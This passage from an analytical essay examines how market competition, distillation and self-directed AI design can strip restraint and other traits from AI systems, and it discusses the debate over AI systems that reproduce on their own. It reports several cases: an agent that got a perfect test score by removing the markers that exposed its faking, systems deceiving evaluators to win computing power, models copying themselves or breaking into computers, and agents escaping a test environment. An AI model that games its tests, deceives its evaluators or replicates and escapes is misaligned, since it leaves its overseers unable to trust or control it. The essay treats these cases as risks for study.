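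Yudkowsky also argues that selection supplies little information. If half of all new firms fail, a firm's survival supplies only about as much information as the answer to one yes-or-no question. A complex feature of a company might take hundreds of such answers to specify, so it must come mainly from the people who designed it. This supports Boudry and Friederich's emphasis on foresight.

The argument is less reassuring about the loss of traits. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that selection can have dramatic effects in a single step, without creating anything complex. He imagined machines that copy themselves until a built-in switch stops them. If one machine produced offspring without a working switch, they would soon outnumber the rest. Losing a trait is often a simple change of this kind. A firm can stop paying for safety training without accumulating adaptations first,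 and the savings could help it in a price war.

Another commenter objected that corporations can copy successful ideas without reproducing. A third replied that American manufacturers were very slow to adopt statistical quality control between the 1930s and the 1980s, despite its proven value. Syverson's figures support the third commenter, because large differences in productivity could hardly last if firms found it easy to copy the most productive ones.

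Unlike corporations, AI models can be copied exactly, but Yudkowsky thinks exact copying would prevent even self-copying machines from evolving. Most new variants of AI models come from developers, who decide what to change and which results to keep.

### Recent decisions by firms and governments

Several recent decisions and proposals concern the traits of AI systems or restraint by the companies that build them, and cost was a prominent reason for only some of them. But these cases may give a misleading impression of how traits disappear, because a company usually announces a policy but may not even know that a cheaper model has lost a trait.

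GPT-4o's users and OpenAI wanted different things. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, and restored it for paying customers within days because many of them missed its warmth. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT in February. The company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

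The effort of maintaining GPT-4o was thus part of the reason for withdrawing it, though OpenAI didn't say that the model was too expensive to run. Families were also suing the company over suicides that they partly blamed on ChatGPT, and the lawsuits may have contributed to the decision. OpenAI said that it had used the complaints about the first withdrawal to improve the personality of later models. If so, those models kept some of the warmth that customers valued.

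OpenAI selected for restraint in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, which cited the Wall Street Journal, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Saving money can't have been the main reason, because the company gave up or postponed the revenue from a new product. Still, restraint has commercial value, because a model that exceeds its instructions could damage a customer's systems and expose OpenAI to lawsuits.

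Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, included a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version that month made the promise conditional. The news publications Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

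Anthropic gave up a restraint on its own conduct, not on its models' behavior, because it risked falling behind. As far as is publicly known, the company had never had to carry out the promised pause, so it was responding to an expected loss rather than one it had suffered. This fits Hendrycks's claim that competition limits what people in charge can choose, and Bostrom's expectation that competitors may abandon an activity that holds them back before any rival has overtaken them. But Anthropic kept a version of the promise for times when it is well ahead, so the decision doesn't suggest that the company had stopped caring about restraint.

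Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has proposed removing a trait for reasons other than cost. In an essay of August 2025, he argued that developers could soon build AI systems that seem conscious, but shouldn't. Although he saw no evidence that existing models were conscious, he feared that people would become attached to systems that seemed conscious and campaign for their rights. He therefore said developers should avoid giving AI systems signs of consciousness, such as claims to have feelings or desires of their own.

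Suleyman's proposal concerns how AI systems appear, and appearance is also what Darwin's breeders could best select. Training a model not to claim feelings could change its words without affecting whatever produces them. If a future system were conscious, the same training might leave its consciousness intact and make it harder to detect. An essay by one executive is weaker evidence than a product decision because it doesn't show what Microsoft or anyone else would do if customers preferred companions that seemed alive.

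In China, the government did the selecting. Rules on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect there on July 15, 2026. A December 2025 draft showed that regulators were especially worried about emotional dependence and excessive use. It would have required providers to remind people to take a break after two hours and to step in when a user showed signs of addiction. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom agents with humanlike personalities as the rules approached.

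The government wanted to protect users, not to make AI cheaper. Cost may still have mattered to the companies, because removing a popular feature can be cheaper than proving that it complies with new rules. A trait can then disappear more completely than the regulators intended. The Chinese rules also show that a government can change many competitors at once. If the authorities enforce the rules evenly, a company that follows them doesn't have to worry about losing users to a domestic rival that ignores them.

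### Copying without the safeguards

A company can also copy the abilities of a competitor's model without its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic claimed that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said they had trained their own models on the answers, a process called distillation, and that models made this way were unlikely to retain the original's safeguards. OpenAI made similar claims about DeepSeek in a memo to American lawmakers the same month.

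Both companies compete with the developers they accuse, so they have an interest in making such claims. It is also unclear from their statements how much the copying contributed to the rivals' models, or how safe those models would otherwise have been. But the mechanism is plausible, because someone who wants a good programming model will ask about programming, and hardly any of the answers will be refusals. Earlier experiments found that distillation on harmless tasks can even weaken refusals the student model had already learned. A rival's student also usually starts from different weights, so it would probably pick up little of the teacher's restraint from unrelated text.

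A hen inherits her parents' genes for brooding along with those for laying eggs, and a breeder needs many generations to separate the two. A company that copies a competitor's model by training on its answers can separate traits from the start by choosing which subjects to ask about. Anthropic claimed that DeepSeek had also used Claude to write acceptable alternatives to politically sensitive questions. If that is true, DeepSeek wanted a kind of restraint too, but one that suited its own government rather than the kind Anthropic had built in.

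Such copying can make restraint less common even if the original developer changes nothing, since a capable model without safeguards may attract new users. It also puts pressure on the original developer, which has paid for the research and must now compete with someone who hasn't. Safety training accounts for only a small part of that difference in cost. It took very little computing in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, so a firm that could afford to copy a leading model could also afford to add some safeguards, if it wanted them or a regulator required them.

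## What happens when AI systems compete, reproduce and design their successors?

Competition can eliminate a trait from AI systems even if nobody decides to remove it. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues demonstrated this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), using small populations of AI agents that earned money by solving arithmetic problems. Altered copies of profitable agents replaced those that went bankrupt.

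### A market for arithmetic

Each population had 20 agents, all running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

In one market, agents were fined 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine for mistakes, but every token of output cost one unit. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the experiment's software chose one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had the model rewrite the survivor's prompt with some variation, and gave the new prompt to a new agent. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts was told anything about prices or results, so they couldn't plan around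 them.

Both markets were harsh at first. An agent with 37 percent accuracy lost an average of

500 × 0.63 − 100

or 215 units a round in the market with fines, and an agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 a round in the market that charged for them. Either would be bankrupt within about five rounds.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. They also ran ten populations without payments, in which the software removed two random agents each round and replaced them with altered copies of other random agents.

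| Condition | Accuracy, first round (%) | Accuracy, last round (%) | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37 | 94 | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37 | 10 | 309 | 160 |
| No payments | 38 | 67 | 310 | 383 |

The charge for tokens ruined the agents' accuracy because the model can hardly multiply large numbers without writing out the steps. Prompts that spread in this market described the model as "a silent calculator" and contained instructions not to show any reasoning. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It was 0.78 in the populations without payments, so the link came from the model rather than the market.

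The Price equation shows how a price on one trait can change another. In the simplest case, an agent's relative fitness falls by a fixed amount b for every token it writes, and the selection term for accuracy is

−b × Cov(tokens, accuracy)

which is negative whenever accurate agents write more. Nobody has to penalise accuracy.

In the populations without payments, no trait gave an advantage, so any change came from chance or from a tendency in how the model rewrites prompts. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent, but the rise was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so with only ten runs it could be chance. Rewriting could also have caused it, because a language model may tend to add detail when it varies a prompt, and detailed prompts may encourage careful work. In that case, rewriting alone could explain about half of the improvement in the market with fines.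 Accuracy in that market still ended significantly above 67 percent, but token use did not end significantly above the 383 tokens of the populations without payments. The evidence for selection is strongest in the market that charged for tokens, where accuracy fell even though rewriting, if it had any effect, would have raised it.

Selection on token use also affected which families of agents survived. In eight of the ten runs with a charge for tokens, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in runs without the charge. Those eight runs lost anything found only in the other 19 founding prompts, even if it had used no tokens, unless a later rewrite happened to restore it.

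The experiment shows that a market can have this effect, but not how often real markets do. It used one model and one kind of task. The researchers chose the prices and adjusted some of the other settings during a pilot. Few tasks depend on written steps as heavily as multiplying five-digit numbers. For a real market to have the same effect, customers would also have to pay full price for wrong answers, which they might do if they couldn't check the answers, but probably not otherwise.

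Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market that both fined errors and charged for tokens. At their prices, an agent with the final averages from the market with fines would have lost 373 units a round in such a market, compared with 510 for an agent with the final averages from the token market. More accurate agents would therefore probably have had the advantage.

The loss was also easy to reverse. The model's weights never changed, so a different prompt could have restored the agents' accuracy. Accuracy disappeared quickly in this market, but the agents kept the ability to be accurate, just as a model trained to refuse keeps the ability to answer.

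### Competition that changes the competitors

Competition can also change agents without replacing any of them. Pilgrim and colleagues describe two experiments of this kind. Batu El and James Zou reported in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) that models fine-tuned to compete for an audience's approval also behaved more harmfully. Zonghao Ying and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts and revise their own instructions after reflecting on their results. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

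El and Zou changed their models through training, and the agents of Ying and colleagues revised themselves. Neither experiment involved selection in a population, so the whole change belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. Such changes can be faster than selection because they don't depend on unsuccessful agents going bankrupt. But the training algorithm or the agent needs feedback about what wins. The population in the arithmetic market changed even though its agents received no information about their results.

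An earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) did involve selection. Agents played a game in which they could donate resources to one another, and the more successful half of each generation survived to advise newcomers. Under this same rule, cooperation increased over ten generations among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell among agents based on GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they couldn't separate the effects of selection from biases in how new agents devised their strategies, a problem that the populations without payments were meant to solve.

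### Successors designed by AI

The model in the arithmetic market rewrote prompts only to vary them. Harris instead considers AI systems that deliberately design their successors, while people decide how much computing power each design receives. He treats the possible designs as a tree, with branches leading from each design to the successors it might produce. A mutation in DNA can reverse an earlier one, but a system would almost never design its own ancestor again, because there are too many alternatives. The number of different programs that fit into one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits.

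In this model, the fitness of a design is the amount of computing that people allocate to its descendants. Average fitness can fall even if people favour good designs, as they presumably will. If every system produces a single successor that is slightly worse than itself, each generation will be worse than the one before, because people have nothing better to choose. In the Price equation, the selection term for fitness can never be negative, but a sufficiently negative transmission term outweighs it.

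A design's success in the long run depends on its whole line of descendants. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent, the average factor by which the line grows per generation. Suppose that design A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Design B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After t generations, A's line has grown threefold and B's by a factor of

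1.5^t

so B's line is larger from the third generation on. A trait that lowers a system's own share of computing can therefore persist if it helps the system design better successors. If curiosity made an AI system slower at paid work but better at research, selection could still favour it.

Harris then adds a "locked" copy, which is identical to the original and can produce only more identical copies. If every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, and fitness has an upper limit, average fitness approaches the highest value that any design can reach. Having worse successors no longer makes a good design disappear. For example, if a design with a fitness of 1.5 produces 10 percent locked copies and 90 percent successors with a fitness of 1, the locked copies are the majority six generations later.

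Weaker conditions don't guarantee this. If each system has only some chance of designing a successor at least as good as itself, average fitness can fluctuate forever. Without an upper limit on fitness, poor designs can keep reappearing in large numbers even if locked copies are possible.

A locked copy preserves every trait of a design, including any that put it at a disadvantage, but unlike an archived file, it has to compete for computing power. If people consistently gave slightly more computing power to an otherwise identical system without a sense of humour, locked copies of the humorous system would make up a shrinking share of the population.

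Competition for computing can also work against honesty. Suppose that a system's fitness is

f = c + d

where c comes from real usefulness and d from deceiving the people who evaluate it. Under the conditions for locking, and if the two parts evolve independently, both rise to the highest values they can reach. Harris therefore suggests allocating computing according to automated tests, since this would remove the advantage of deceiving human evaluators. Systems might still exploit flaws in the tests. Deception would also lose its advantage if evaluators detected it often enough and penalised it heavily, because d would then be highest for an honest system.

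Harris's model leaves out strategic behaviour and communication between AI systems. It also doesn't allow two lines of descent to merge, though developers often borrow from several predecessors at once.

### Three speeds of adaptation

Deliberate design should be faster than selection among variants that arise without any goal. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculate the difference in a simplified world. In each generation, one of two conditions holds for everyone, and only individuals whose behaviour suits it have offspring. Let p be the probability of the first condition, f the share of a lineage's members that bet on it, and m the number of offspring of each successful individual. The lineage's average growth rate, on a logarithmic scale, is

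log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

which is highest when f equals p. A lineage whose members all bet on the more likely condition would die out the first time the other one occurred. If f differs from p, the lineage loses

p log(p / f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − f))

compared with the best possible growth rate.

In Lo and Zhao's main example, p changes permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new conditions, and the rest behave in the old way. They compare three ways in which the population can adapt. In Darwinian evolution, every lineage keeps its behaviour, and the lineage with the better behaviour spreads. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned, so the old lineage closes 10 percent of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the better one in each generation. In agent-directed evolution,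 the old lineage first tries out one or more variants of its behaviour, each of which closes a random share of the gap, up to half. It keeps the best variant and then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

The table gives the average number of generations until only a small part of the original growth loss remains.

| Growth loss remaining (%) | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
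|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the better behaviour is so rare at first. Its growth advantage is 0.081 per generation, so it needs

ln(10,000) / 0.081

or about 114 generations to become 10,000 times as common relative to the old one. If one individual in 100 had the better behaviour at the start, this would take half as long. The sticklebacks of Loberg Lake had a similar head start.

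The other speeds follow largely from the assumptions. The growth loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so a lineage that closes 10 percent of the gap in each generation still has about

0.9^(2t)

of the loss after t generations, which is 1 percent after 22. Lo and Zhao chose the 10 percent as an illustration and did not measure it in any AI system. With their other values, Lamarckian evolution is certain to be faster in the long run only if learning closes more than 7.8 percent of the gap per generation. They also assume that every variant and every lesson is a step in the right direction. The table therefore explains why directed change can be faster, but can't predict the speed of change in real AI systems, whose generations may also differ greatly in length.

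Lo and Zhao then let search and learning pursue the wrong target. If the evaluator rewards a behaviour of 0.5 when 0.6 would be best, the lineage approaches 0.5 as quickly as it would have approached 0.6. Its growth loss falls from 0.081 to 0.020, so the problem appears three-quarters solved, but the rest of the loss remains. Trying more variants only brings the lineage to the wrong target sooner. Individuals with the right behaviour would eventually take over if any survived, but with a growth advantage of only 0.020, their ratio to the others would take about 460 generations to rise 10,000-fold.

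Similarly, if an AI system searches for cheaper successors and evaluators check only price and programming skill, a wider search is more likely to find one that is cheaper because it lacks restraint.

Something similar happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system from 2025 in which coding agents modify their own code and the software keeps the versions that do well in tests. Lo and Zhao mention that one agent, which was supposed to stop pretending to use tools, got a perfect score by removing the markers that revealed when an agent had pretended.

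### How much AI research AI systems lead

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

Anthropic reported these figures itself and notes that it used its own models to rate the work. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. If the figures are roughly right, AI systems are beginning to take over the design of their successors, while people still decide which designs receive computing power and which ones customers can use. This is the division of labour in Harris's model.

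The percentage doesn't measure how much Claude influences the traits of later models. A system that leads a project to speed up chips will hardly affect its successor's character, but one that writes the examples for post-training may affect it a great deal. It could weaken a disposition unintentionally, as human developers have, and do so in more projects than people can check closely.

### When people no longer control reproduction

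People would no longer do the selecting if AI systems began to reproduce on their own. The journal PNAS published an exchange in 2026 about how close this is. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes two kinds of scenario. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, success depends on whatever helps a system survive and spread in an open environment.

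Researchers have created ecosystems of this kind inside isolated computers. In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. The first program had 80 instructions. Ray later found parasites with 45, which had lost the instructions for copying themselves and used their neighbours' instead. Nobody had set out to remove this ability. The bacterium *Prochlorococcus* similarly relies on neighbouring microbes to break down hydrogen peroxide. The parasites show that software can lose traits in the same way as bacteria if nobody controls its reproduction.

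Müller and colleagues believe that some current methods of AI development are becoming more like an ecosystem, and their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who had written about domestication with Friederich, disagreed in a commentary for the journal. In a longer version of his argument, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that people chose the programming tests that determine which agents have offspring. None of the agents reproduces outside the experiment.

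Müller and colleagues also argue that nobody centrally controls models whose weights anyone can download, since users, hobbyists and competitors all copy and modify them. Boudry replies that medieval farmers also bred their crops without a central plan. He adds that AI systems are less likely to converge on a single selfish type if many people select for different things, just as dog breeders have produced many breeds.

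Boudry's comparison seems right as far as it goes, because people with different tastes are still breeders. But having many breeders can help preserve some traits and make others less effective. A playful model can survive as long as a few people like it enough to keep running it. Restraint meant to keep anyone from misusing a model can fail if one person trains it out and shares the result, even if most copies still have it.

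Müller and colleagues point out that people have bred animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which hardly affect how easily people can control them. Developers, by contrast, select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may make the systems harder to control. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it is a poor guide to agents that write software and use the internet.

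In their *Reply to Boudry*, published in July 2026, Müller and colleagues add that even controlled breeding can go wrong. Breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Statistics support this concern. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about

3 / 10,000

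at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. With a million uses a day, that would be 300 failures a day. Boudry concedes the point in a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, but notes that breeders had always judged animals by their visible traits until genetics allowed them to do more. That is true, though a rare defect in one sheep does less damage than the same defect in a million copies of an AI model.

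The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction, or broke into other computers to do so. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this is not yet a consequence of evolution, but think it could lead to an ecosystem. A commenter on Boudry's later essay mentioned the July 2026 attack on the software company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment. For evolution to follow from such incidents, the agents' copies would have to persist, differ from one another and pass these differences on.

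The two sides interpret apparent deception by AI models differently. Müller and colleagues argue that deception, whether it comes from evolution or training, gives AI systems power over people and could help them gain the ability to reproduce. Boudry considers the apparent deception mostly imitation. A model trained on many stories about scheming machines can continue such a story, just as it can declare its love when continuing a romance. He says deception in biology serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction, whereas a language model in use has no such stake in whether its lie succeeds. Developers who notice deception usually try to train it out, so it may even be a disadvantage, but this argument doesn't apply to deception they miss. In Harris's model, successful deception wins more computing power for a system's descendants, even if the system has no interest in having descendants.

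Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that appeals to this principle have done harm, for example by discouraging nuclear power, which left people breathing pollution from fossil fuels. Both sides support a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves. They disagree mainly about how soon such agents could appear and how much damage the agents would cause.

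Both sides expect that escaped systems would be hard to eliminate, because attempts to destroy them would favour the ones that are best at evading destruction. Suppose that a countermeasure removes 99 percent of ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones, which make up one in 1,000 at first. The ratio of evasive to ordinary copies then grows by a factor of

0.5 / 0.01

or 50 each time. After one round, 5 percent of the survivors are evasive, and after two rounds 71 percent are. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in the same way. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, without a final victory for either side.

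Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose judging how close a system is to evolving by checking whether it can create new instances of itself, whether changes to its prompts, memories or code persist in later instances, whether it has ways of producing variation, whether some variants do better than others, and whether it has access to outside resources such as cloud computers. The arithmetic market met the first four conditions, though the experimenters' software did the copying. Its agents had no outside access beyond a tool for submitting answers.

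Rana and Singh also want developers to keep records of descent for prompts, memories, added weights and other parts of high-impact systems. They intend this as a safety measure, but it would also help developers trace and restore lost traits. If a system had become less playful over 50 revisions, the records would show which revisions to examine and which version to restore.

### Which differences would remain

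An ecosystem of AI systems would by definition lack human selection, which is one of the four differences between AI systems and organisms. People could not keep a burdensome trait in the population just because they liked it. The trait would persist only if it helped the systems survive or burdened them too little to matter.

Exact copying would continue, since it depends only on computers. A system that copied its weights without changing them would keep its restraint for as long as its descendants existed, but variation in prompts could still suppress that restraint, as it suppressed arithmetic in the simulated market. People could also archive older models, but they could not restore a lost trait to systems that no longer obeyed them.

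Deliberate removal would continue only if the systems designed their successors. In a population like Tierra's, traits would disappear only because copies without them happened to arise and do better. A system capable of design could remove a trait before competition forced it to, as a firm can. It could also keep a trait it valued, but Bostrom's argument would then apply to the system itself, since rivals without the trait could outgrow it.

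Changing billions of weights quickly requires chips, which escaped systems might find hard to get. Removing refusals probably takes very few, but pretraining a large new model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months. Escaped systems could therefore remove traits long before they had enough chips to train a successor from scratch. Without new pretraining on human text, they would have no regular way to regain lost human traits, just as fish in a sealed cave can't regain lost traits by breeding with surface fish.

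Escaped systems would still start with the traits their developers gave them. A commenter on Boudry's first essay observes that feral dogs keep much of the friendliness that people bred into their ancestors, and expects the same of AI. But the first systems to escape would probably be atypical, because a model that reliably refuses to copy itself without permission would leave no descendants in the wild. The population could therefore lack that restraint from its first generation.
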